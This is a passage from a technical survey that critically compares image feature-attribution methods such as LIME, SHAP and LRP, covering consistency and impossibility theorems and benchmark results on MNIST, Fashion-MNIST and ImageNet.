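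SHAP is not consistent, and it is efficient only for the original image and the baseline. Using one function for every version of the image instead preserves consistency at the expense of efficiency. For the four-patch classifier, the linear function with the lowest root-mean-square error over all sixteen versions is the surrogate from LIME with equally weighted masks. Its error is 0.25, and it gives the full image 1.0 instead of 1.5.

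Allowing two explanations eliminates the error. The function 1 + 0.5 p4 is exact when patches 1 to 3 are all on, and 0.5 p4 is exact otherwise. But neither function gives patches 1 to 3 any credit. These patches matter only in the rule for choosing between the functions, so a user who sees only one function would miss their influence.

Zhang and colleagues also prove a quantitative version. If several explanations each cover part of the versions, then

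total error + total distance of the explanations from their average ≥ error of the best single explanation

For linear explanations of the four-patch classifier, the bound is 0.25. Using several explanations can lower the error, but only if they differ. The bound is small when the classifier is almost linear in its features, so the theorem doesn't show that inconsistency is large in any particular network.

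### Interaction terms

One reply is to give credit to groups of features as well as single ones. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) calls a method of order 1 a feature attribution method and one of higher order an interaction attribution method. For on/off patches, the four-patch classifier is exactly

f = p1 p2 p3 + 0.5 p4

An explanation that gives 1 to the group of patches 1 to 3 and 0.5 to patch 4 predicts every possible removal correctly. When patch 1 is removed, the group's term becomes zero. The best function that uses only single patches and pairs still has an error of 0.125, half that of the best linear function.

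Zhang and colleagues fit such terms with Harmonica, a Lasso regression on products of features. They compared it with other methods on IMDb movie reviews and on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each divided into 16 superpixels and classified by a ResNet-101. Their "truthful gap" is the explanation's squared error minus the lowest error possible with terms of up to three features.

| Method | Largest group | Gap on ImageNet | Gap on IMDb |
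|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1 | 0.738 | 5.343 |
| SHAP | 1 | 2.023 | 1.390 |
| Shapley Taylor | 2 | 0.474 | 7.005 |
| Faith-SHAP | 2 | 0.430 | 15.528 |
| Harmonica | 2 | 0.660 | 0.540 |
| Harmonica | 3 | 0.246 | 0.174 |

LIME has a lower gap than SHAP on ImageNet, as it does on the four-patch image, where the corresponding values are 0.06 for wide-kernel LIME, 0.21 for SHAP and 0.88 for the local attributions. The measure weights all masks equally, and wide-kernel LIME minimises exactly this error. On IMDb, SHAP has the lower gap, so LIME has no general advantage.

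Zhang and colleagues say that Harmonica outperforms all the other methods on this measure, but on ImageNet only the version with triples does. The version with pairs does worse than Shapley Taylor and Faith-SHAP, which also use pairs. The Lasso penalty or sampling noise is probably responsible, because in theory a perfect fit with pairs would have the smallest gap possible for any method that uses pairs.

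Longer explanations are also harder to read. 16 superpixels form 120 pairs and 560 triples, and 60 form 1,770 pairs and 34,220 triples. The 784 pixels of an MNIST digit form about 80 million triples. A pattern spread over ten superpixels would need a term with ten factors, and the explanation would gradually become as complicated as the network.

### What a complete explanation guarantees

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, define consistency in yet another way, as the probability that two inputs with the same explanation have the same predicted label. They prove that SHAP is perfectly consistent in this sense. Its values add up to the score minus a constant, so two inputs with identical values must have the same score and hence the same label. LIME lacks this guarantee because two inputs can have the same simplified features,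 and therefore the same explanation, but different predicted labels.

This doesn't contradict Zhang and colleagues. The full four-patch image and the image without patch 1 have different SHAP values, so the measure doesn't compare them. The guarantee is also weak evidence of faithfulness, because any method with completeness has it. A method that attributed the entire difference in score to the top-left pixel of every image would also be perfectly consistent.

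Consistency is hard to estimate from data when explanations never repeat. Dasgupta and colleagues estimated it for SHAP explanations of boosted decision trees on six tabular datasets. The true value is 1, but on Adult, a census dataset, the estimate was 0.02 with the original SHAP values and 0.95 after rounding them to one decimal place. On a chess dataset, the same rounding left the estimate at zero. They didn't test images, where hundreds of attributions per explanation would make exact repeats even less likely.

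Their other measure, sufficiency, is closer to keep-and-repeat. It is the probability that other inputs with the property named in an explanation get the same label. Suppose the four-patch classifier outputs "yes" for scores of 1 or more, and all sixteen versions of the image are equally common. The explanation "patch 4 is on" has a sufficiency of 1/8, since only one of the eight images with patch 4 on gets a "yes". The explanation "patches 1 to 3 are on" has a sufficiency of 1.

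This result depends on which images occur in practice. If patches 1 to 3 were on whenever patch 4 was, "patch 4 is on" would also have a sufficiency of 1. For LIME and SHAP, Dasgupta and colleagues examine only consistency, because it is often unclear which other inputs a list of weights applies to.

### The same attributions, different behaviour

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask whether a user can infer a model's behaviour from an attribution alone. Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is linear in this sense if, when a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function.

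The user wants to know how the score changes when one feature moves slightly, for example whether it rises or falls. Bilodeau and colleagues treat this as a test between two hypotheses. They prove that

specificity ≤ 1 - sensitivity

where each term is the lowest probability of a correct answer over all models that fit the relevant hypothesis. Someone who ignored the attribution and tossed a coin would do as well.

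An example with one-pixel images shows why. Three models all give a score of 1 both when the pixel's value is 0.8 and at the baseline of 0. Near 0.8, one model's score rises with brightness, another's falls and the third's stays constant. Completeness requires an attribution of 0 for all three because each model's two scores are equal. Bilodeau and colleagues generalise this by constructing a model with any chosen attribution and any chosen behaviour near the image.

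The theorem's two main assumptions are that the baseline puts some weight outside the small range of values the user asks about, and that the class of possible models includes the necessary piecewise linear functions. ReLU networks easily meet the second condition. The theorem doesn't apply if the user already knows that the model is linear. It also doesn't cover LIME, and it covers an LRP rule only if the rule is both complete and linear.

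Repeated removal is a different task, since it moves features all the way to the baseline. Completeness does guarantee the right prediction for removing everything. But a similar ambiguity affects partial removals. The additive classifier

h = (p1 + p2 + p3)/3 + 0.5 p4

has the same SHAP values as the four-patch classifier. For h, the Shapley predictions of 1.17, 0.83 and 0.5 are all correct, while the four-patch classifier's score is 0.5 each time. Someone who sees only the SHAP values can't tell which classifier produced them. Local attributions have the same problem, since the four-patch classifier without its ReLU has the same ones and really would fall to -1.5.

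The theorem considers the worst model in a very large class, and training may never produce such a model. Bilodeau and colleagues address this partly with a simple family of models, f = axⁿ - x, where a is drawn from a normal distribution. At x = 1, for suitable baselines, the sign of a complete and linear attribution disagrees with the slope in between 25% and 50% of models. They also tested trained networks, including some for MNIST, and SHAP was close to random guessing in almost all cases. On the image datasets, gradients and their version of LIME were also close to random guessing, although the theorem covers neither. Completeness and linearity alone therefore can't explain the failure on images.

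Switching to another method with similar axioms may not help much. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) argues that methods with completeness, linearity and zero credit for irrelevant features tend to produce similar attributions. These axioms don't guarantee similarity, though. The fixed-order attributions in the section on SHAP (0, 0, 1 and 0.5) satisfy all three but differ greatly from the Shapley values.

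Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then querying the model directly. To detect whether a small change in one feature can move the score by at least ε, they evaluate the model at n random values of that feature within a distance δ. If the score can't change faster than L times the feature, this test never raises a false alarm, and its sensitivity is

1 - (1 - 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

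With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five evaluations give a sensitivity of 92%. For ten pixels that can change together, a sensitivity above 90% is estimated to take about 20,000 evaluations, and the number of evaluations grows exponentially with the number of features.

Removals to a fixed baseline take less computation to check because each feature has only two states. Three evaluations give the exact scores after removing patches 1, 2 and 3 in turn. Testing every combination of 60 superpixels would take about 10^18 evaluations, but a user can use the attributions to choose a few groups and measure the effect of removing those groups together.

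## What tests on MNIST and similar datasets found

Researchers often test attribution methods on MNIST because a small network can be trained on it in minutes and explaining its images takes little computation. MNIST has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. Fashion-MNIST has the same format and number of images, but its ten classes are kinds of clothing, such as trousers, coats and sandals. Both datasets differ from ordinary photographs in ways that help some explanation methods and hinder others.

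### Black backgrounds, thin strokes and easy classes

About four fifths of the pixels in a typical MNIST digit are black, which is also the usual baseline. A deletion test that replaces pixels with black therefore has no effect on the background, and it favours maps that highlight only the strokes, as gradient times input, most LRP rules and SHAP with a black baseline do automatically. It disadvantages the plain gradient and SHAP with sampled background images, because both can assign relevance to black pixels. If 20 of a map's top 78 pixels are in the background, the test alters only the other 58.

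Filling pixels with the average brightness reduces this bias but does not remove it. The average MNIST pixel has a brightness of about 0.13 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), so the fill changes a white pixel by about 0.87 and a black one by about 0.13.

Thin strokes are a problem for LIME because they divide into few natural superpixels. If the whole stroke of a handwritten 1 is one superpixel, LIME can show that the stroke matters but not which part of it. Users can choose smaller superpixels, but these no longer correspond to distinct parts of the picture. *A lightweight hybrid deep learning approach for fashion mnist classification* (Ahmad, Lashari and colleagues, 2026) uses a maximum distance of 3 or 5 for quickshift instead of the LIME package's default of 200. All pixels in such a small image are less than 39 pixels apart, so the default limit would have practically no effect.

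Small images also make comparisons easier, because segments and pixels are close in size. Gevaert and colleagues divided images into about 100 segments, or about eight pixels each on MNIST. Measures that remove segments agreed better with measures that remove pixels on the two small datasets than they did on larger images. A coarse LIME map is therefore at less of a disadvantage on MNIST than on a photograph.

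The classes are also easy to tell apart, particularly the digits. Chen and colleagues trained a small network that separated 3s from 8s with 99.7% accuracy. Ahmad and colleagues' Fashion-MNIST network was right 91.47% of the time, and its most common mistake was classifying a shirt as a T-shirt. When it was right, it gave the correct class an average probability of 0.96.

A classifier's high confidence can hide the effect of removing evidence. Suppose there are two classes and the logit for "3" is 10 higher than the logit for "8". The probability of "3" is then 0.99995. Halving the difference to 5 lowers the probability only to 0.993, so a test based on probabilities shows little change. This puts explanations of the probability, including most LIME explanations, at a disadvantage when only a few pixels are missing. Gevaert and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring logits, and Chen and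 colleagues by measuring log-odds, which in this example equal the difference between the two logits.

Most MNIST networks have only a few layers. Gradients become noisier with depth, so gradient times input and epsilon-LRP probably look better on MNIST than they would on a deep network.

### Black pixels that matter

The evidence for a digit includes places where there is no ink, and a test that only blacks out pixels can miss this. *c-Eval* instead holds the pixels in an explanation fixed and changes the others. Its measure, also called c-Eval, is the size of the smallest change that makes the classifier choose another class. A large value is good because it means the decision is hard to change while the explanation's pixels stay the same.

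Suppose the four-patch classifier outputs "yes" at scores of 1 or more. The full image scores 1.5, so its score must fall by 0.5 to reach the boundary. The smallest change that does this, in Euclidean distance, is 0.28 if all patches can change, 0.29 if patch 4 is fixed and 0.33 if patch 1 is fixed. An explanation that reports patch 1, as the local attributions do, therefore gets a higher c-Eval score than one that reports patch 4. If patches 1 to 3 are fixed, no allowed change to patch 4 can take the score below 1.

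For a linear classifier with two classes, the smallest change to the unreported pixels that switches the class is the winning class's lead divided by the length of those pixels' weight vector, where each weight is the difference between the two classes' weights. The best explanation therefore reports the pixels with the largest weights, positive or negative, regardless of brightness, so a black pixel counts as much as a white one if turning it white would change the class.

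*c-Eval* compared eight explainers on 1,000 MNIST images and two classifiers, one from the SHAP paper and one from the DeepLIFT paper. The explainers were LIME, SHAP, Grad-CAM, DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients, LRP, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient. Each selected 10% of the pixels, except LIME, which came as close to 10% as its superpixels allowed. The study divided each result by the smallest change that altered the prediction when no pixels were fixed, so that images classified with different levels of confidence could be compared.

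SHAP scored exceptionally high. For one handwritten 4, it was the only method to mark the black area at the top, where white pixels would turn the digit into something else. Exact SHAP values there would be zero with an all-black baseline, so the comparison images must have had some lighter pixels in that area. The choice of comparison images may explain part of SHAP's lead.

The study provides little evidence about LRP because it used gradient times input instead. If black is stored as 0, gradient times input gives the gap in the 4 zero relevance and so can't keep it from being filled, whereas LRP's zB rule could assign relevance to the gap.

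The measurements were also approximate. Finding the smallest change is slow, so the MNIST comparison used two faster methods that follow the network's gradient and find a change that works, but not necessarily the smallest one. In an example on a photograph, the more careful method gave 0.6297 for a LIME explanation and 0.6154 for a plain square in the centre of the image, which ignores the classifier. The faster gradient-sign method gave 1.3120 and 1.2962. LIME did better with both methods, but by only 1% to 2%.

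*c-Eval* supports its measure by comparing its rankings of explanation methods with earlier ones, including those from human tests in the SHAP paper. Its ranking matched the one from DeepLIFT's original MNIST test, except for DeepLIFT's own position on the digits 4 and 8. That test erased pixels to turn one digit into another, such as an 8 into a 3. Agreement with earlier rankings makes the measure more plausible, but it doesn't independently confirm that those rankings were right.

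Another experiment in the study compared three versions of a small network called LeNet. One was trained on ordinary digits, and the other two were also trained on digits altered to cause errors. LIME then explained their predictions on 4,000 test images. On average, the normal network shared fewer than 75% of its reported features with either of the others, although all three were more than 95% accurate. Networks with similar accuracy may rely on different pixels, but LIME's random masks could also cause some of the difference. Repeating LIME on the same network would show how much its explanations vary because of the masks.

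### Shapley estimates with few evaluations

Chen and colleagues also found that pixels outside the strokes can matter. They tested their C-Shapley method on 1,000 images of 3s and 8s, using the average pixel brightness as the baseline. In a 3 that the network classified as an 8, and an 8 it classified as a 3, the pixels that C-Shapley ranked highest were those that could form the other digit. One would expect a faithful explanation of these mistakes to highlight such pixels, though two images are only an illustration.

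The main test in the C-Shapley paper masked the top-ranked pixels and measured how far the log-odds of the predicted class fell. C-Shapley consistently did better than KernelSHAP, the size of the gradient, and an estimator that samples random feature orders. The paper didn't test LRP, and it left out LIME because LIME explains superpixels instead of single pixels.

Each method could run the classifier 3,136 times per image, or four times per pixel. Switching on 784 pixels one at a time requires 783 partly masked images, so the estimator based on random orders could complete only about four orders. KernelSHAP had about four masks for each coefficient it estimated. C-Shapley used every square of up to 4 by 4 pixels, which takes 2,814 masks and no random draws. The test therefore shows that C-Shapley ranks pixels better when evaluations are limited, but not that it would beat accurate Shapley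 values.

### How much it means to beat a random map

The benchmark by Gevaert and colleagues covers more methods and measures. For each of the two small datasets, they trained a network with two convolutional layers and a fully connected layer of 128 units, and explained 256 correctly classified images. Their methods included LIME, KernelSHAP, DeepSHAP and gradient times input, but not LRP under its own name. Gradient times input can substitute for epsilon-LRP if the network uses only ReLUs.

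Researchers compared each method's explanations with a map of random numbers, using measures that included deletion, insertion, Sensitivity-n and infidelity. On MNIST, most methods were significantly better than the random map on nearly all measures. On Fashion-MNIST, several methods, including guided backpropagation and the Grad-CAM family, did much worse than the rest. LIME, both SHAP versions and gradient times input were not among the weaker methods.

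However, a random map is easy to beat on MNIST. The deletion test removed at most 15% of the pixels, or about 118. If a digit has 150 pixels that aren't black, a random map would remove about 22 of them. A map that copied the image's brightness would remove 118 of them, erasing most of the digit without using the network. Gevaert and colleagues suggest an edge detector as a stronger comparison. The image itself would be another good comparison on MNIST.

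With 256 images, a method also needs an average advantage of only about 0.2 standard deviations to be significant at their 1% level, even after a correction for 17 methods. They report effect sizes, but scale them so that the best method on each measure has a value of 1. Readers therefore can't tell from the scaled numbers whether even the best method is much better than chance.

Gevaert and colleagues compared DeepSHAP with DeepLIFT on each image. On MNIST, DeepLIFT scored better on most images for almost all measures, although DeepSHAP takes much more computation. One possible reason is that the test replaced removed pixels with the dataset mean, which is 0 after the images are normalised, and 0 is also DeepLIFT's default baseline in the software they used. DeepSHAP averages over several baselines, so it may have matched that value less closely.

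Most measures ranked the methods more consistently from image to image on the two small datasets than on the others, but consistency was still fairly low for most measures. No measure of correctness was best across all the datasets. Gevaert and colleagues therefore advise testing methods on the data and network in question. Their results for the parameter-randomisation test support this advice, because XRAI, a method that scores regions, passed on MNIST but failed on other datasets.

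### A reference from logic

Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2023), in *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation*, compared LIME and SHAP with exact logical explanations instead of removing pixels. They start from the abductive explanations described in the previous section, which are minimal sets of features that guarantee the predicted class. A feature's formal attribution is the share of these sets that contain it:

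attribution of i = (number of minimal sets that contain i) / (number of minimal sets)

When the four-patch classifier needs a score of 1 to answer "yes", patches 1 to 3 form the only minimal set, so each has a formal attribution of 1 and patch 4 has 0. When it needs a score of only 0.4, patch 4 alone forms a second minimal set, so all four patches have a formal attribution of 1/2.

The researchers tested the method on two pairs of digits (1 and 3, 1 and 7) and on small chest X-rays showing either pneumonia or normal lungs. For each task, they explained 15 test images, once at full size and once reduced to 10 by 10 pixels. The classifiers were boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. These classifiers were 99% accurate on the digits and 83% accurate on the X-rays.

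The table compares LIME and SHAP with the formal attributions. The error is the sum of the absolute differences over all pixels, after scaling the attributions to lie between 0 and 1. Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree, from -1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

| Task | LIME error | SHAP error | LIME tau | SHAP tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 3, 10 by 10 | 11.50 | 10.07 | -0.15 | 0.48 |
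| 1 or 7, 10 by 10 | 12.64 | 8.28 | -0.33 | 0.47 |
| X-rays, 10 by 10 | 17.32 | 17.90 | -0.02 | 0.24 |
| 1 or 3, 28 by 28 | 49.66 | 22.77 | -0.80 | 0.42 |
| 1 or 7, 28 by 28 | 55.10 | 24.92 | -0.79 | 0.34 |
| X-rays, 28 by 28 | 62.94 | 31.55 | -0.66 | 0.24 |

SHAP is closer to the reference in every row except for the error on the small X-rays. The errors look large partly because they add up over many pixels. For full-size images of 1s and 3s, they average 0.06 per pixel for LIME and 0.03 for SHAP.

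LIME's tau values of about -0.8 are harder to explain. Random noise would bring the correlation towards 0, so it can't almost completely reverse the ranking. The cause must be systematic, perhaps the way the comparison handled the many pixels with equal attributions.

Yu and colleagues conclude that LIME's and SHAP's attributions are quite wrong. This conclusion assumes that formal attribution is correct, which there are good reasons to question.

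SHAP and formal attribution can disagree partly because formal attribution explains the predicted class, while SHAP often explains the score. When the four-patch classifier needs a score of 1, patch 4 can't change the predicted class, so its formal attribution is 0, even though SHAP ranks it first for the score.

Shapley values and formal attribution can disagree even about the same output. If the classifier needs only 0.4 to answer "yes", the Shapley values are 3/4 for patch 4 and 1/12 for each of the others, because patch 4 can produce a "yes" alone while the other three have to be on together. Formal attribution gives all four patches 1/2, because it counts a set of one patch the same as a set of three. Dividing the Shapley values by the largest gives 1 and 1/9, so the "error" of these exact values against formal attribution would be about 1.67.

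Yu and colleagues also define a weighted version that divides each set's contribution by its size. In the four-patch example, it would give patch 4 an attribution of 1/2 and the others 1/6 each. In their experiments, the two versions were almost identical after rescaling, so set size may matter less there than in the example.

Another problem is that a minimal set has to guarantee the class for every combination of values of the other pixels, including combinations that don't look like any digit. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this can make the sets unnecessarily large. A pixel may be in a set only to exclude an image that would never occur. SHAP and LIME use unnatural images too, but they average over them, whereas a single image classified differently is enough to disqualify a minimal set.

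The comparison also drops the signs of LIME's and SHAP's attributions, so strong evidence against a class counts the same as strong evidence for it. For full-size images, the exact calculation takes too long, so the reference is the formal method's own estimate after two hours. Shorter runs of the same method naturally approach that estimate, so their better scores don't show that it is correct.

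The experiment shows that LIME and SHAP can differ greatly, even on images as simple as a 1 and a 7. This result may not apply to the two methods on neural networks, and the experiment did not test LRP, which needs a layered network.

### What a wide spread allows one to conclude

Ahmad and colleagues compared LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients on 200 randomly chosen Fashion-MNIST test images. Their network combines two convolutional layers with an attention layer and has fewer than 500,000 weights. For SHAP they used GradientSHAP with 50 background images. They ran LIME with 250 masks per image and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline and 24 steps. They measured faithfulness by how far the probability of the predicted class fell after deletion.

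According to second-hand figures, masking the top 10% of pixels produced an average drop of 0.352 for SHAP, 0.327 for Integrated Gradients and 0.301 for LIME, with standard deviations near 0.4. They need checking against the article before being cited, but they can help show what such a spread would mean.

The spread is close to the largest possible, because a quantity between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.35 can't have a standard deviation above 0.48. If we ignore the occasional rise in probability, the probability must barely fall for many images and fall almost completely for others. The average drop would then describe most individual images poorly.

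An average can be precise even when the spread between images is large. With 200 images, each average has a standard error of about 0.4/√200 = 0.028. If the three methods had each explained different images, the gap of 0.051 between SHAP and LIME would have a standard error of 0.04. A gap at least that large would occur by chance in about 20% of such tests, so it would be weak evidence that SHAP is better.

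But all three methods explained the same images, and an image that loses its class easily may do so with any of them. What matters is the variation in the difference between two methods on each image. If their drops have a correlation of r, the standard error of the gap is

0.4 × √(2(1 - r)/200)

The standard error of the difference between two methods' averages is 0.028 if the correlation r between their scores on the same images is 0.5, and 0.018 if r is 0.8. The gap between SHAP and LIME would be significant at the 5% level if r were above about 0.58. The gap of 0.025 between SHAP and Integrated Gradients would need a correlation of about 0.9. Showing whether the ranking is reliable would require reporting more than the averages and standard deviations, such as the standard deviation of the differences or how often each method scores better on the same image.

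Even a reliable difference between the methods could come from the settings. LIME used only 250 masks, and its top pixels were selected as whole superpixels. The study also ranked pixels by the absolute value of their attributions. A pixel that counts strongly against the class could therefore be among the first removed, although removing it would raise the class's probability. This could affect the three methods differently.

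Ahmad and colleagues also see agreement between methods as evidence that explanations are right. For trousers, LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and the attention maps all highlight a vertical band in the middle. The researchers identify this band as the seam and call the agreement strong convergent evidence that the network relies on it. But trousers occupy a narrow vertical area in the centre of the image, so any map that favours the garment over the background would highlight a similar band. Removing the seam while keeping the outline would better test whether the network relies on the seam.

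### Tests with known relevant pixels

In tests on boosted trees, some pixels are known not to matter, because a pixel that appears in none of the trees' decisions can't affect the output. Yu and colleagues used 25 trees of depth 3 per class. A tree of that depth has at most seven decision nodes, so with two classes the model can use at most 350 of the 784 pixels. Any attribution to the remaining pixels, of which there are at least 434, is an error regardless of which reference is used. Counting these errors would be a fairer test of LIME and SHAP than measuring their distance from the formal attributions.

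Researchers can test whether an explanation is faithful by training a neural network on images where they know which pixels determine the label. Suppose each image shows a random digit, and the label depends only on whether there is a white square of 4 by 4 pixels in the top left corner. A network that learns the task perfectly has to use that corner, because the digit is unrelated to the label. For an image with the square, a faithful attribution map gives those 16 pixels the largest values. A random map would place about 2% of its highest-scoring pixels there.

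Images without the square are a harder test because the evidence is a black corner, and SHAP with a black baseline, gradient times input and LIME with a black fill all assign it zero attribution. The digit has no influence either, so the whole map should be close to zero. If a program divides the map by its largest value for display, tiny errors on the digit can look like strong evidence. Anyone running a planted test therefore needs to include images of both classes and check the original attributions as well as the rescaled map.

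Such a test has the advantage that the correct location doesn't depend on a choice between deletion and insertion. But a method that finds a bright square in an empty corner may fail when the evidence is spread over several strokes.

### Rankings that conflict

The MNIST evidence for LRP comes mainly from the epsilon rule, and none of the five comparisons above tests a composite LRP rule. In *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models*, the epsilon rule did better than LIME on both deletion and insertion, but this doesn't show that other LRP rules would too.

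The table compares the main results and marks two conflicts. In conflict A, SHAP did better than LIME in *c-Eval* and was closer to the formal reference on digits, but LIME did better in the patch-removal test by Sevillano-García and colleagues, which included Fashion-MNIST. That test measured something different from the other two comparisons because it compared the surrogate's predictions with the network's. Conflict B concerns SHAP and DeepLIFT, and may come from different SHAP versions, baselines or measures.

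| Study and data | Methods compared | Measure | Ranking | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *c-Eval*, MNIST | SHAP, LIME, DeepLIFT and five others | smallest change outside the reported pixels that alters the class | SHAP first | A, B |
| Gevaert and colleagues, MNIST | DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP | share of images won, on several measures | DeepLIFT above DeepSHAP on almost all measures | B |
| Gevaert and colleagues, Fashion-MNIST | LIME, SHAP, gradient times input and others | advantage over random maps | LIME, SHAP and gradient times input above guided backpropagation and the Grad-CAM family | none marked |
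| Chen and colleagues, 3s and 8s | C-Shapley, KernelSHAP, random orders, gradient size | fall in log-odds | C-Shapley first | none marked |
| Yu and colleagues, digit pairs | SHAP, LIME | distance from formal attributions | SHAP above LIME | A |
| Ahmad and colleagues, Fashion-MNIST | SHAP, Integrated Gradients, LIME | fall in probability | SHAP, Integrated Gradients, LIME (second-hand figures, reliability unclear) | A, if confirmed |
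| Sevillano-García and colleagues, four datasets including Fashion-MNIST | LIME, two SHAP versions | agreement between surrogate and network after patch removal | LIME above both SHAP versions | A |
| *Benchmarking and Survey*, MNIST | epsilon-LRP, LIME | deletion and insertion | epsilon-LRP above LIME | none marked |

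## Whether the results hold for natural images and larger networks

Photographs and medical scans have far more pixels than MNIST digits, rarely have empty backgrounds, and usually go through much deeper networks. Gevaert and colleagues found that results differ by dataset, so a ranking of methods on digits needs retesting on larger images.

### A comparison of 17 methods

In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024), Klein, Lüth and colleagues presented LATEC, one of the largest comparisons to include LIME, KernelSHAP and LRP. They applied 17 methods to ImageNet photographs, aerial images and retinal scans, using two convolutional networks (ResNet50 and EfficientNet-b0) and a vision transformer for each dataset. They scored the maps with eleven measures of faithfulness, six of stability (which they call "robustness") and three of how few pixels a map highlights.

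Because the measures have different units, Klein and colleagues ranked the methods from 1 (best) to 17 on each measure, after combining each method's scores over all datasets and networks. The table gives the average ranks.

| Method | Mean faithfulness rank | Best and worst faithfulness rank | Mean stability rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSHAP | 4.8 | 1 and 12 | 7.7 |
| GradientSHAP | 5.9 | 1 and 11 | 4.2 |
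| Gradient times input | 7.1 | 3 and 15 | 9.8 |
| LRP | 12.5 | 1 and 16 | 11.2 |
| KernelSHAP | 14.3 | 8 and 17 | 14.5 |
| LIME | 14.7 | 9 and 17 | 14.5 |

SHAP estimators appear at both ends of the table, so anyone claiming that SHAP is more faithful than LIME needs to name the estimator. KernelSHAP had a clear lead over LIME in some of the digit tests, but that lead has almost disappeared here. Klein and colleagues note that an earlier study in which KernelSHAP looked highly faithful used smaller images.

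LIME probably ranks low partly because superpixels are coarse. It came last on deletion and insertion but 12th on a deletion test that removes whole segments. It also did much better on point clouds, which describe a three-dimensional shape by a set of points, where it had the best mean faithfulness rank of 14 methods, 5.2. Klein and colleagues advise against LIME and KernelSHAP for inputs with many dimensions, partly because the results depend on a segmentation that takes a long time to tune.

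LRP's rank depends on which propagation rules it uses. Klein and colleagues used gamma and epsilon rules in the convolutional networks and the z⁺ rule in the transformer. Gradient times input, which equals epsilon-LRP in a ReLU network, ranked more than five places higher on average than LRP with these rules. LRP also highlighted the fewest pixels of any method, and Klein and colleagues think its maps leave out pixels that matter.

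For transformers, they recommend the method of Chefer and others. Its mean faithfulness rank was 7.5, but it came first on three of the eleven measures and last on another.

All these ranks are relative, so the best of 17 methods could still be unfaithful. Klein and colleagues say they did not test how faithful any single method is in absolute terms. They also chose each method's settings by looking at its maps, which may favour settings that produce plausible-looking maps.

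### How far the measures agree

The eleven faithfulness measures agreed better than chance on how to rank the methods, but not closely. The standard deviation of a method's ranks averaged about 3.4, compared with about 4.9 for random rankings, and this average hardly varied between networks or datasets.

Klein and colleagues also tested whether each method's ranks varied significantly less than random ranks in each of the nine combinations of dataset and network. On faithfulness, GradientSHAP passed in all nine, KernelSHAP in seven, LIME in five and LRP in two. LRP came first on sufficiency, so a study that used only that measure would have ranked it the most faithful method, but it came between 11th and 16th on the other ten measures.

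Averaging over many measures gives extra weight to those that are nearly the same. Three of the six stability measures divide the change in the map by a relative change in the image, the output or the network's internal values. LIME ranked 17th and LRP 15th on all three. Counting these three measures as one would improve LRP's mean stability rank from 11.2 to about 9.3, and LIME's from 14.5 to about 13.3.

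Klein and colleagues found that rankings mostly carried over from one image dataset or network to another. The main exceptions were LRP and the Grad-CAM family, whose rankings varied more between architectures. This supports applying results from photographs to retinal scans, but LATEC contains no digits, so it does not directly test whether MNIST rankings carry over.

### Measuring stability under small image changes

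Many stability measures start from one that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed in 2018. As Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, write it, the measure for an image x is

L(x) = largest value of ‖E(x + δ) - E(x)‖ / ‖δ‖

where E(x) is the attribution map and δ is any change to the image up to a chosen size. A large value means that at least one small change to the image alters the map a great deal.

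Suppose patch 1 of the four-patch image has a brightness of 0.01 and the other three have a brightness of 1. The score is 0.51, and epsilon-LRP gives attributions of 0.01, 1, 1 and 0.5. Darkening patch 1 to 0 lowers the score only to 0.50, but the input to the ReLU falls to zero and the attributions become 0, 0, 0 and 0.5. The map changes by 1.41 when the image changes by 0.01, a ratio of 141. SHAP with a black baseline gives patches 1 to 3 about 0.003 each before the change and 0 after it, so its ratio is only 0.58.

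Some related measures use the size of the change in the map without dividing it by δ, and others divide it by the change in the network's output. Most studies apply these measures after adding small random noise to the image. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar object that images in practice are also rotated, shifted, brightened or darkened, and compressed, and that earlier tests often compared maps even when the predicted class had changed.

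### LIME and Grad-CAM under realistic changes

Their benchmark, FASS, compares LIME, GradientSHAP, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM. It uses four pretrained networks and about 70,000 images from ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and MS-COCO, a collection of photographs with several objects in each. The researchers rotated each image by 15 degrees, shifted it by 20 pixels, brightened it by half, added noise, or compressed it strongly as a JPEG. They compared the explanation maps for the original and altered images only if the network's top class stayed the same.

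The FASS score averages three numbers: structural similarity (how alike two maps look in small windows), the rank correlation of all values, and the overlap of the top 100 values. Before averaging, the benchmark rescales the rank correlation so that unrelated maps get 0.5 instead of the usual 0. The table shows the ImageNet results with the correlation on its usual scale.

| Method | FASS score | Structural similarity | Rank correlation | Top-100 overlap |
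|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.722 | 0.885 | 0.93 | 0.314 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.457 | 0.706 | 0.21 | 0.060 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.429 | 0.681 | 0.14 | 0.037 |
| LIME | 0.332 | 0.342 | 0.16 | 0.072 |

LIME also scored lowest on CIFAR-10 (0.368 against 0.717 for Grad-CAM) and MS-COCO (0.320 against 0.671). Its rank correlation of 0.16 is weak, although Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar say that LIME preserves the order of importance comparatively well. They did not test LRP.

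Some of the gap arises because the comparison doesn't first rotate or shift the new map back, so a map that follows the object perfectly still counts as changed. Grad-CAM is affected less because its maps start as a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels of the image, which is larger than the 20-pixel shift.

LIME, in contrast, has to segment the altered image again and draw new masks, so its score includes variation that would occur even if the image were unchanged. Its top-100 overlap is also hard to interpret. With about 100 superpixels per image, a typical superpixel covers about 500 pixels, all with the same coefficient. The top 100 values can therefore all come from one superpixel, in an order that depends on how the program sorts ties.

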